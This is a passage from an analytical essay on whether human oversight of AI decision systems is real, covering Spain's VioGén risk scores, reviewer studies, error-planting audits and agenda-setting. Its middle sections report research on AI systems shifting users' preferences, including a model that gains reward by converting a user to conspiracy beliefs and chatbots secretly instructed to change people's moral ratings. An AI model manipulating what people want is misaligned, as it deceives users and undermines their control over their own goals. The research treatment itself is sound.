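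Suppliers also have more time to comply because an amending law postponed the high-risk rules, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the act's third annex, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. They were postponed partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

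In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, sent to federal agencies in April 2025, requires special safeguards for "high-impact" AI, which it defines as AI whose output is a "principal basis" for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. This can include tools whose outputs a person reviews. But an agency may argue that a reviewed tool falls outside the definition because the principal basis for the decision was the official's own judgement, with the tool as one input among several. A critic can reply that an official who accepts nearly every output has no other basis for deciding. The same dispute could arise over any of the systems discussed here, and knowing that the official had authority to disagree would not help to settle it.

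### Risk scores for domestic violence in Spain

The best-known example of a rarely used override is probably in VioGén, a system the Spanish Interior Ministry has run since 2007. When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, police officers fill in a questionnaire and the software calculates her risk of further violence. The score affects whether she gets police patrols near her home, a place in a shelter or only basic advice. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) describes a version with 35 risk indicators, each marked as present or absent. The software adds the weights of those present and assigns one of five levels, from no appreciable risk to extreme risk. Officers can follow a score this simple as readily as one from a much more complex modern AI system.

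Eticas, which audits algorithms, reports that officers kept the score in 95% of cases. *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) concludes from this figure that human oversight has become a formality and the recommendation a concealed decision. An officer who sees "low risk" first may interpret everything the woman says in that light, and the label determines which protective measures come next. Eticas cites reports that officers relied on the scores more when the COVID-19 pandemic increased their workload.

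The 95% figure does not measure how often officers thought the software was right, because Eticas found that they could raise a score but not lower it. An officer who thought a woman's score was too high had to leave it unchanged, and the statistics counted that as agreement. The rule makes sense if underestimating the danger is the worse mistake. The figure may also be out of date, since Eticas took it from a study published in 2014 and the ministry has replaced the questionnaire since then. However, the New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) also gives a figure of about 95%, so the rate may have stayed the same.

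Officers also had no say in the cutoffs between risk levels. The developers wanted few dangerous cases in the lowest level, even if that meant more false alarms, and most serious cases rated above medium risk. They also wanted the number of women at each level to fit the resources available to protect them. An officer could change one woman's protection by raising her score, but could not change how much danger the police as a whole would leave unaddressed.

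Lobna Hemid was murdered in 2022 after VioGén had rated her as low risk. Sanz Gallardo reports that 55 of 247 women killed after a police evaluation had low or negligible scores. That figure comes from The New York Times through another organisation, and the denominator seems to have changed in the retelling. In its 2024 investigation, the newspaper counted 247 women killed since 2007 after a VioGén assessment, but the 55 came from a judicial review of 98 of those deaths. Of the reviewed deaths, the share with low or negligible scores was therefore 56%, rather than 22%.

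Even the higher figure is consistent with the scores being useful. About 85% of active cases had low scores in November 2024. If that share was typical of the whole period, and the 98 deaths were typical of all 247, the rate of killings per case would have been between four and five times higher among women with higher scores than among women with low scores. The true difference in danger may have been larger, since women with higher scores got more protection. Some women with correctly calculated low scores will still be attacked, because a low score means only that violence is unlikely.

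These figures don't show whether the officers' power to raise scores did any good. Judging that would require knowing how many of the 55 women had told an officer something that should have raised their score, and what happened to the women whose scores officers did raise. If a raised score led to patrols and no attack followed, the officer may have saved a life or may have been wrong about the danger.

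The ministry overhauled the system in January 2025. In VioGén 2, the software can no longer label a woman as facing no risk, officers have to enter more information, and some women receive personalised protection plans. Sanz Gallardo sees this as an attempt to let officers use more of their own judgement again. It could have that effect, since an officer who has to record the circumstances of a case is more likely to notice when the score does not fit them. But the ministry could remove the lowest label without officers catching any more mistakes.

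Opinions of the new version differ. *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas de violencia de género están saturadas* (Bolaños, 2026) reports that a specialist prosecutor considers it a "good" tool. The same month, the regional government of Madrid asked for an urgent review because only 1% of active cases were at high or extreme risk, according to *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos* (López Quiroga, 2026). The national figure under the old system was about as low, at 0.85% in 2021, which weakens the complaint, though the share may still be too low. In December 2026, *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (Borraz, 2026) reported that the ministry was preparing a new protocol with further risk factors after analysing dozens of murders and attempted murders. That may well improve the scores, and officers would then have fewer mistakes to catch.

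### What reviewers catch

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and argues against relying on human reviewers. Some of the policies restrict decisions made without any person, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and some require human input to be meaningful. Green objects that they mostly assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although research suggests that people are bad at judging the quality of an algorithm's output and at knowing when to overrule it. Green also argues that a reviewer's presence can make a faulty system look acceptable, and that the reviewer then gets the blame for its mistakes.

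Green would make the institution responsible instead. According to *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, the proposal would require the institution to justify and evaluate the system it wants to use before the plan goes through democratic review and approval. An agency that wanted to rely on human oversight would need evidence that the oversight works. The agency should bear that burden of proof, but the proposal assumes that such evidence can exist. Some of the evidence is more favourable to reviewers than Green's conclusion suggests.

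*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines how staff on a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, responded to incorrect risk scores. The staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, with the help of a score based on public records. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to show wrong scores for some families, and the staff did not know which scores were wrong. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the staff's decisions. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

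This is unusually good evidence, because the errors and the families were both real. It shows that staff followed wrong scores less than correct ones, not that they caught every mistake. The staff also had information that the score did not take into account, because they had heard the caller describe what was happening to the child. In Spain, the officer's main source is the same interview that supplies the answers to the questionnaire. If a frightened woman leaves something out, neither the officer nor the software will have that information.

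In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied American bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release a defendant before trial. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm would have, and most of those judges chose no better than chance. The other 10% performed better than the algorithm. Neither an average for the court nor a count of how often each judge overrode would have distinguished the two groups.

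*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a chatbot, which they were free to ignore. For half of them, chosen at random, the researchers planted mistakes in the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored about 73% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for the others.

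So the training did not fully protect them, although it's difficult to say how much harm the bad advice did, because the comparison group had good advice, which may have raised its scores, and no group went without advice. Written cases also leave out the patient, who might have said something that made a doctor doubt the chatbot. Together with the Allegheny study, the trial suggests that reviewers do better when they have information that the system lacks. Two studies of such different work can't establish that, but it would explain why just telling people to be careful achieves so little.

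### Why agreement rates mislead

Suppose two housing offices each review 1,000 outputs from the same system, of which 70 are wrong. Each office overrides 50, so both agree with the system 95% of the time. In one office, caseworkers read the files, and 45 of their overrides correct a real error, so they catch 64% of the errors. In the other, caseworkers have to show that they are exercising discretion, so they pick 50 files to override at random. They can expect to catch only 3 or 4 of the 70 errors, or about 5%.

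A third office could also reach 95% even if its caseworkers work through every file in good faith and reach their own answers, because they have the same blind spots as the system. They make all 70 of its mistakes and 50 more of their own, so every override replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

| How the office reviews 1,000 outputs | Wrong outputs corrected | Correct outputs overridden | Errors after review | Agreement with the system |
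|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads files and spots most errors | 45 | 5 | 30 | 95% |
| Overrides at random | about 4 | about 46 | about 112 | 95% |
| Reads files but shares the system's blind spots | 0 | 50 | 120 | 95% |
| Never overrides | 0 | 0 | 70 | 100% |

The first office improves on the system, but the other two would have served their tenants better by never overriding it. A regulator who demanded more overrides as proof of independence could therefore make decisions worse, and would not be able to tell from the agreement rate.

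To see why the rate contains so little information, let e now be the share of outputs that are wrong, h the share of wrong outputs that reviewers override, and f the share of correct outputs that they override. Then

override rate = eh + (1 − e)f,

error rate after review = e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f.

An agreement rate of 95% means that reviewers override 5% of the AI system's decisions. Both very good and very bad reviewing can produce that rate, because it doesn't show how many overrides correct a mistake and how many reverse a correct decision. For yes-or-no decisions, overriding reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right.

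A low override rate can still be informative if the system's error rate is known. If an office overrides 10 of 1,000 outputs and 70 are wrong, it can't have caught more than about 14% of the errors. If only 8 are wrong, the same 10 overrides could include all of them. If VioGén scored 15 in every 100 women too low, officers who raised 5 in every 100 scores would have left at least two thirds of those women at risk of too little protection. But researchers can't do this calculation with real figures until they know how many scores were too low, and a count of murders does not provide that number.

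The override rate should also fall as systems improve, without anyone becoming less careful. This makes a fixed target for overrides a bad idea.

### Planting errors

Finding out what reviewers do with outputs known to be wrong would settle the matter. The housing office could begin with its ordinary records by having auditors check all 50 overrides. They would find that 45 were right in the office that reads its files and about 4 in the office that chooses at random. This check takes little work and distinguishes the two offices, but to estimate how many errors the reviewers missed, the auditors would also have to check a random sample of the outputs that the caseworkers left alone. About 26 in every 1,000 of those would be wrong in the office that reads its files, and about 70 in the office that chooses at random.

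Such audits take more work when a system makes few errors. If only 1% of outputs were wrong, auditors would have to check about 1,000 files to find ten errors. The office could plant errors instead. Its software would occasionally show a caseworker a false result, such as a refusal based on last year's income, and record whether she changed it. If she didn't, the software would restore the correct decision before any letter went out, so no tenant would lose money. Airports already test screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage.

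Twenty planted errors would usually be enough to tell the first two offices apart, since one would catch about 13 and the other about one. With a hundred planted errors, an office that caught 64 could be reasonably confident that its true rate was between 55% and 73%. Measuring each of the 40 caseworkers separately, at 20 errors each, would require planting 800 in a year. That is more than the 700 the system makes by itself, so the caseworkers would be reviewing a noticeably worse system than the real one. The bail study suggests that individual differences can be large, so the office might still test individuals, a few at a time.

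The planted errors have to resemble real ones. If they are crude, such as an income with an extra zero, caseworkers will catch nearly all of them and the office will learn very little. The office should also count how often caseworkers override correct outputs, because someone who rejects everything will catch every planted error. It would probably have to tell staff that some files contain planted errors. They might then read more carefully, which would be welcome, but the measured catch rate would hold only while the testing continued.

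Planting errors would be much harder to justify with VioGén. Nobody should give a woman a false low score to see whether an officer notices, even if a computer would correct it a minute later. The police could instead use closed files, with the names removed and the later events hidden. If testers changed the answer to the question about weapons from "yes" to "no" and left the rest of the file as it was, they would know the resulting score was wrong without knowing whether the woman was later attacked. The wrong scores in Allegheny County were errors of this type, so the researchers could identify them without knowing what later happened to each child.

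A regulator could ask for these results too. The ICO wants organisations to record how a person was involved in each decision. It would learn more about that involvement from a finding that caseworkers caught 64 of 100 planted errors and overrode few correct outputs than from 10,000 signatures. The results would also help show who governs. An office that catches most of the errors still has considerable authority even if it agrees with the system 95% of the time, but one that catches 5% of them has left nearly all of its decisions to the system, whatever its rules allow.

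That authority may extend only to the kinds of error the office has tested. Suppose the supplier quietly raises the threshold for paying rent aid from 0.2 to 0.25. A caseworker who opens the file of an applicant at 0.22 will find the right income, the right address and a refusal that looks reasonable. She could check every file that year without discovering that the policy had changed. To find out whether anyone would notice, the office would have to plant the change itself, perhaps by running a month of closed files at the higher threshold and seeing whether anyone asked why there were so many refusals.

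## Whether people still set the goal when the system shapes their choices

Caseworkers can miss a change of policy because each file they open looks reasonable, and the director who sets policy can make a similar mistake. Suppose the housing director approves the AI system's objective in writing, reads its proposals for new policies and chooses among them. This approval is weaker evidence that the director is in charge if the system drew up the list of proposals or gradually changed what the director cares about.

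### Keeping options off the list

The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz complained in 1962 that their colleagues studied power only by watching who won disputed decisions. They argued that power has a second "face", which people exercise by keeping disputes from reaching a decision, so that officials debate only safe issues. A researcher who counts a council's votes would miss this kind of power if it kept the council from ever discussing evictions.

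Suppose the director wants to clear a backlog of applications and has four policies to choose from. Each policy has two scores out of ten, one for speed and one for fairness, and the director weights fairness at 0.6 and speed at 0.4.

| Policy | Speed | Fairness | Director's overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Decide from the form alone | 9 | 2 | 4.8 |
| B. Check the form against official records | 8 | 4 | 5.6 |
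| C. Phone everyone the system would refuse | 5 | 8 | 6.8 |
| D. Hold a hearing for every applicant | 2 | 9 | 6.2 |

From the full list of four policies, the director would choose C. If the system proposes only A and B, the director chooses B. Nobody has lied to or pressured the director, and B is the better of the two, but the office ends up with a policy the director would have ranked third.

The short list also distorts the record of what the director wants. The director would choose B from the full list only if the weight on fairness were between about 0.33 and 0.43, but would choose B over A alone at any weight above 0.33. Someone who knew about all four policies, but not that the director had seen only two, would conclude that the director cares more about speed than fairness. A system that learned from past choices might make the same inference and propose faster policies next time.

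Requiring the system to propose a minimum number of options limits this power. If it must propose at least two of the four policies, it can get the director to choose B, C or D, but never A, which loses to all the others. If it must propose three, it can only get the director to choose C or D. The requirement only protects the director if the system can't fill the list with policies nobody would want, such as a slower version of A.

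Even when the director sees a full list, the system can shape the choice if it also produces the scores. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that AI's authority often begins before the final decision, when need becomes a predicted cost or merit becomes a score. If the system measured fairness by how similarly applicants are treated, it would ignore the 300 tenants who never get past the upload page. Policy A might then score 8 for fairness instead of 2. Its overall score would be 8.4, and the director would choose it from the full list.

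*Nondecisions and Power* (1975) objected that Bachrach and Baratz had failed to separate covert control from a general bias in how a community works. The same distinction applies to the system, which may leave out C because its supplier doesn't want to pay for phone calls, or because the text it learned from rarely mentions phoning tenants. In both cases the tenants lose the same policy, and the omission helps determine what rules bind them. But the council could hold the supplier to account for a deliberate omission, whereas it would need ideas from people who know about phoning tenants to correct an accidental one.

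### Recommendations that a model rarely gives

Asking the system for more options may not help if its training makes some recommendations very unlikely. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026), of the Bank for International Settlements, studies this problem for organisations that buy AI models from outside. Developers give a model "alignment" training to make it safer and more honest. The organisation can change its instructions to the model, but not that training. Park calls the recommendations it can still get from the model the "behavioural feasible set".

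Suppose a model favours option B over option A in a share b of its answers when the question is neutral. Let κ be the furthest that new instructions can move its pattern of answers, using a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions called Kullback–Leibler divergence. The organisation can get the model to favour A only if

κ ≥ ½ ln[1/(4b(1 − b))].

The right-hand side is about 0.51 when b is 0.9, 1.61 when b is 0.99 and 2.76 when b is 0.999. A model's answer is therefore much harder to change when the model nearly always gives it than when it usually does. Nobody outside the developer can observe κ, so Park tested how often models changed their recommendations.

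Park wrote 20 business dilemmas in which one option fitted developers' published principles and the other served the firm's interests. In one, tests on a food production line show contamination that is below the legal limit but rising. The firm can keep producing and monitor the levels, or stop and find the source. Park put each dilemma to four models 50 times in neutral terms, and 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure: duties to shareholders, a financial crisis and competition from rivals. Park counted a reversal when a model that had favoured the principled option in neutral terms recommended the other one most of the time under pressure.

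| Model | Dilemmas where it favoured the principled option without pressure | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before alignment training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (66.7%) |
| Llama after alignment training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (8.8%) |
| GPT | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25.0%) |
| Claude | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (1.7%) |

The commercial models never reversed on physical safety or honesty. They differed most on the welfare of third parties, where GPT reversed in 78% of cases and Claude in 11%. A firm that chose between them on price probably wouldn't have known that it was also choosing how often its adviser would reverse on that subject.

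A rigid model may be giving good advice when it still recommends stopping the production line at a firm short of money, since a shortage of money doesn't make the food safer. Park describes the commercial models as structurally unable to supply some recommendations, but three short prompts can't establish that. A detailed policy with reasons might have changed their recommendations more. The comparison between the two versions of Llama probably exaggerates the effect of training. In the ten dilemmas that counted, the earlier version had favoured the principled option in only 58% of its answers on average, so a small shift could reverse its preference. All four models were small, and newer models may behave differently.

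Park's other experiment involved no pressure, so it is harder to dismiss. Both versions of Llama ranked five groups by priority in eight business decisions, such as how to cut costs. Before alignment training, the model put shareholders first in 69% of its answers and customers first in 8%. Afterwards, it put shareholders first in 28% and customers first in 42%. The priorities were about as unequal as before, but they favoured different people. A firm that used either version without running such a test would not know which priorities it had adopted.

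The director can still choose a policy that the model never recommends, so the developer's influence depends on how far the director relies on the model for ideas. Park suggests that organisations may rely on models most for their most divisive decisions, because people can avoid an argument when a system rules out some of the options. If so, the treasurer and the tenants' union might welcome a recommendation that settled their dispute, and gradually lose the habit of settling such disputes themselves.

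### Changing what people want

In 1974, the political theorist Steven Lukes added a third kind of power to the two that Bachrach and Baratz had described. This is the power to shape what other people want, so that no grievance arises. It is hard to show that someone would otherwise have wanted something different, since a contented person and a manipulated one may give the same answers.

Suppose the system's reports emphasise waiting times, and over a year the director's weight on fairness falls from 0.6 to 0.3. The director now sees all four policies, with accurate scores, and picks A. A scores 6.9 by the new weights, while C scored 6.8 by the old ones, so the director is slightly more satisfied than before. But by the old weights, A scores 4.8 and is the worst of the four.

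A system doesn't need a hidden agenda to cause such a change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show that ordinary training can reward it. Developers usually train a system to maximise a total of the form

Σ R(s, a, s′),

where R is the reward for taking action a in situation s and ending up in s′. This treats people's preferences as fixed. Carroll and colleagues write the reward as R_θ instead, where θ stands for the person's state of mind, and let the system's actions change θ.

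In the paper's main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. If it does, he becomes a believer and wants more. The first showing scores −100 by his original preferences, and each later one scores +100 by his new ones. If the system scores each showing by Bob's preferences at the time, its total is zero after two showings and positive after three. A system that plans far enough ahead will therefore convert him, even though he would have objected at the start.

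Making a system plan less far ahead doesn't reliably solve this problem. A system that considers only the next step may post clickbait, which attracts clicks immediately but loses the user's trust later. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose preferences the system should serve, and find a weakness in each.

| Preferences that count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The system gains by making the person easier to please |
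| Those the person has at the end | Earlier objections no longer count, so the system has a free hand |
| Those the person had at the start | The system may stop the person from changing their mind |
| Those the person would have developed without the system | The system can't help the person improve on them, and may still influence the person harmfully |
| Current ones, if the system leaves their development unchanged | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
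| Current ones, looking one step ahead | The system is less capable and may still manipulate |
| One set that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to make that declaration |
| Every set the person could come to have, each of which must rate the system at least as highly as its absence | Doing nothing may be the only option that qualifies |

Whether the system should serve Bob's original preferences depends on why they changed. Suppose the director's weight on fairness fell from 0.6 to 0.3 because the system had correctly shown that 200 families lost their homes while waiting for a phone call. The weights and scores would be the same as before, but most people would call this learning, and a system that held the director to 0.6 would be obstructing it. Carroll and colleagues likewise point out that a different story about Bob, with the same mathematics, can make the influence on him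 look welcome, so the mathematics can't identify the right preferences.

Someone has to choose which preferences count, and no choice is neutral. If the supplier trains the system on the director's monthly satisfaction ratings, it has chosen the preferences the director holds when giving each rating, perhaps without realising it. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

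### Experiments on AI advice

Experiments suggest that AI systems can change what people value, especially when instructed to. In an early experiment, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant changed both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

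The effects may last. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then followed secret instructions to argue for greater leniency if a rating was high and greater strictness if it was low. On average, the low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and the high ones fell from 7.5 to 7.1. Both changes were still there two weeks later. Ratings did not change after chats with a neutral chatbot, which people found as likeable and convincing as the persuasive one.

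The study was small, and only 26 people supplied the data on stricter judgements. Extreme ratings also tend to drift towards the middle when people repeat them, and the chatbot was pushing ratings in the same direction. The neutral condition is an imperfect comparison because its ratings started close to the middle, but Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out this drift as the explanation.

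Influence can also fail or backfire. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people discussed US defence spending with chatbots that presented the same facts in either pacifist or fiscally conservative terms. People moved towards the chatbot's position when its values matched their own, and away from it when they didn't. An adviser that wanted to change the director's mind would therefore probably have more success if it talked about fairness. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that people seeking advice were more likely to choose an AI adviser that shared their values but recommended a different decision than one that agreed with them on both. This may reflect a healthy wish to hear an alternative, but it also gives an adviser that wants to change someone's mind an opportunity to do so.

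A system may shift people's priorities without trying to persuade them. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), 200 Americans wrote advice on other people's dilemmas. Most of them first spent up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The chatbot's instructions named no values and forbade it to recommend anything. The others read a fixed AI-written list of considerations. Those who had chatted put more weight on personal interests, such as achievement, relative to social ones. The shift was small to moderate (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations) and had disappeared by the next task. Their advice did not become detectably more alike. A passing shift could still matter if the director signs an eviction policy straight after the conversation, because the policy stays in force after the director's priorities have returned to normal.

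The best evidence against a large effect comes from *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), which asked people how they would split a real £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Those who consulted ChatGPT gave £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 for those who consulted another person and £30.40 for those without advice. None of the differences was statistically significant, though the figures are also compatible with the chatbot having reduced donations by as much as £10. People rated the chatbot as more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers, so trusting an adviser does not necessarily mean following its advice.

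One reason may be that people influenced the model rather than the reverse. When the researchers asked it directly how to split the money, it gave everything to charity in all 20 trials. The amounts it suggested in conversation averaged about £37, close to what the human advisers suggested. It also affirmed what the person was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. A system like this might not change the director's aims, but it would be a poor check on them.

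None of these experiments followed officials who used one system for years to make decisions about other people. They make it plausible that a system could change the director's weights, but they don't justify assuming that it has.

### A rule that players voted for

Preferences can also guide a system openly, through votes. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an AI system to design a way of sharing money that people would vote for. In each of ten rounds, four players received coins and chose how many to put into a common fund. One player received ten coins a round, and the others received between two and ten, depending on the group. The fund grew by 60% and was then divided among the players under a sharing rule.

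Suppose the rich player receives ten coins and contributes five, while the other three receive two each and contribute both. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. An equal split gives everyone 4.4. A "libertarian" rule returns what each player put in plus 60%, which is 8 for the rich player and 3.2 for each of the others. A "liberal egalitarian" rule pays people according to the share of their coins they contributed, which gives the rich player about 2.5 and the others about 5 each. Under this rule, the rich player loses money by contributing and may stop, which leaves less for everybody.

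The AI system learned by playing against simulated people that the researchers had trained to imitate real players. It arrived at a version of the liberal egalitarian rule that returned almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half of their coins. New groups of people then played ten rounds under this rule and ten under a rival, and voted on which to use for a final bonus game. The AI's rule won 66.2% of the votes against the equal split, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian one. In the most unequal groups, it did no better than the liberal egalitarian rule. The AI's rule also won 62.4% of the votes against human referees who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote.

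This is good evidence that an AI system can find a rule that people prefer to the obvious alternatives. It also complicates the idea that a system that shapes people's choices must be working against them. It is less clear who governed the players.

The experimenters had the most power. They invented the game, decided who would be rich, and made majority approval the measure of success. They also chose the rival rules, so voters could only pick between two options, and nobody could vote to start with equal shares. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Deep mechanism design* that researchers who train a system this way must decide whom to ask and how to combine the answers, and that votes alone leave out the deliberation and leadership that democracy also needs. They describe a later method that starts from a random rule and improves it through about seven rounds of voting,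 so researchers don't have to devise rivals. The experimenters still make the other choices.

The system used its instrument independence to write a rule that nobody had asked for, and it governed each group to the extent that this rule bound them for ten rounds before anyone voted. The players could then vote to reject the rule. If three of the four players voted for it, the group had a 75% chance of playing the bonus game under it, so no player could gain by voting against their real preference.

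The training also gave the system no way to win by changing what voters wanted, because the simulated players voted by a fixed formula based on their payouts. A system that sought the approval of the same citizens year after year would have that opportunity. Koster and colleagues say their results do not support "AI government", and that elected representatives should keep control of implementing policies.

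### Testing whose goal it is

To find out whether the director still sets the goal, the housing office could record the director's judgement before the system gives any advice. Maier and colleagues recorded people's answers before they received advice, and these first answers accounted for roughly two thirds of the variation in the final ones. If the director writes down a weight of 0.6 in January and acts on 0.3 in December, someone can ask what changed. A reason that others can check, such as the 200 families, suggests that the director learned something. If the director can't give one, or returns to 0.6 after hearing the other side from the tenants' union, the system has probably been setting part of the goal. The record might make the director stubborn, since people often stick to a view they have put in writing, so the office should treat a change as something to explain rather than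 a failure.

To find missing options, the office needs a list that the system didn't write. *Nondecision Making* recommends challenging this kind of power by bringing more people into the process and informing them better. Suppose each caseworker or tenant who draws up an independent list has a 50% chance of thinking of C and, separately, a 50% chance of thinking of D. One person would then list at least one of them 75% of the time, and two people would do so about 94% of the time. The director would prefer either policy to B, so asking just one or two people could reveal a better option that the system left out. The lists have to be independent, though, because people who ask the same AI model for ideas may leave out the same things.

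The office could also check whether the system's recommendations follow the director's weights. Four policies can form 11 different lists of two or more. At a weight of 0.6, the right answer is C if it is on the list, otherwise D if it is on the list, and B when only A and B remain. Testers could put all 11 lists to the system, then change the weight and repeat the test. *Choice via AI* (2026) gives a formal condition for whether an adviser's mistakes could all come from misreading the lists rather than from inconsistent choices. But an adviser that always put speed first would be consistent, so the office has to compare the answers with the director's weights.

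These tests become harder to run the longer the office has used the system. After five years, the system may have influenced all of the director's judgements, and the caseworkers may think only of the policies it usually proposes. The council would do best to record its weights and its list of options before it installs the system. If the system is already in use, the council could ask people who have never used one, such as a newly elected councillor or the tenants.

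## The criteria applied to systems in use

Before an AI system in Utah prescribed anything, officials wrote down what it had to achieve and when it would have to stop. Few other governments have left such a clear record. Utah's system and three others are a harder test of the five questions than the imaginary housing office was: who set the objective and its weights, who can override the outputs and with what information, how hard it would be to remove the system, what the people affected can contest, and whether results have improved. Some answers are missing because the governments of Albania and the United Arab Emirates have described their plans more fully than their operations, and the scoring of American transplant candidates appears here only in outline.

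### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, Utah allowed an AI system from Nolla Health to issue new prescriptions for acne. The system is already prescribing for some patients, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the service starts at $4.99 a month and that physician oversight decreases in three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

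The state's description is stricter in places. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, two independent physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage. The system can move to weekly reviews after the fact only if, over hundreds of cases, it has agreed with physicians at least 95% of the time and missed no "hard stops", which are factors that rule a patient out, such as pregnancy, severe acne or being under 18. In the last stage, physicians audit at least 10% of cases each month. The accounts differ on the number of physicians and the timing of the last check, but in both, the system takes over the decisions from physicians after the early patients.

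The company proposed the objective, and the state's AI office and Division of Professional Licensing had to approve it. They confined the system to mild treatments applied to the skin, so it can't order pills or any controlled substance. The conditions for moving to the second stage also give failures different weights. The state tolerates one disagreement in 20, but a single missed hard stop keeps the system from advancing. This is close to the strict ordering of objectives that Tucker recommends for independent agencies. Such an ordering would have been unworkable for rent aid, but it works here because the system can send any doubtful patient to a doctor.

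A clean record on hard stops is weak evidence if it covers few cases. Suppose one applicant in ten has a hard stop, and the system misses 5% of them. It would have about a 60% chance of missing none among the first 100 applicants, but only about 8% among the first 500. The state's insistence on hundreds of cases therefore matters a good deal, because a move after 100 patients would rest on much weaker evidence.

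The system would currently be easy to remove. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months from the day the service opens. The office can grant up to two one-year extensions, and it can end the pilot at any time and for any reason. Amending the protocol is harder because the company must also sign. An official who wanted 98% agreement instead of 95% would have to persuade the company, though the office's power to end the pilot should make that easier.

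The state has already tightened the rules for an earlier pilot, in which a system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The system could originally have moved beyond advance review after 250 prescriptions in total, but it now needs 250 in each group of medicines. Under the old rule, 240 renewals of common blood pressure drugs could have helped it qualify to renew another drug without advance review, even if physicians had checked its renewals of that drug only once or twice. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot, and the Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The board advises on pilots, but the two state bodies must approve them.

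Patients can contest much of what the system does. They can ask for a free consultation with a physician at any hour, and they keep the right to sue for malpractice. The company's terms of service may not exclude its liability for physical harm. A patient whose cream doesn't work has little to sue over, so the consultation is probably more useful to her. She has no say in which creams the system may prescribe, but she can read the list in the agreement, which the state publishes.

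It is too early to say whether results have improved. The main benchmark won't show this either, because it measures how often the system's prescriptions agree with physicians', not whether patients' skin improves. If the pilot is meant to reach people who would never have seen a doctor, the useful comparison is with no treatment, which an agreement rate doesn't provide.

### Albania's virtual minister

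In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister who would make public tenders "100% incorruptible". DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) notes that the constitution requires every minister to be a natural person. Accordingly, the Albanian Government's official cabinet list does not include Diella among the members, and it gives Rama responsibility for the "establishment and functioning" of the virtual ministry. Diella therefore has no vote in cabinet and no formal authority over a tender.

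Diella did not have much real authority either. A month after the announcement, DW found no evidence that it made decisions. It was still a chatbot that answered simple questions on a government website, and the government had given no details of its training data or of who supervised it. In August 2026, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* reported that the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders.

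The government plans a larger role for Diella. In a speech on the coming year's budget, published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama announced that the government was ready to start building a new electronic procurement system. Diella would assemble a file on each company from more than 40 public registers. It would also supervise the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of spending limits and the evaluation of bids. In its introduction to the speech, the agency promises that humans will still make the decisions. The headline of 24 Orë's *Rama* quotes the prime minister as aiming for procurement "entirely" through AI, which is consistent with that promise only if "procurement" excludes the decisions.

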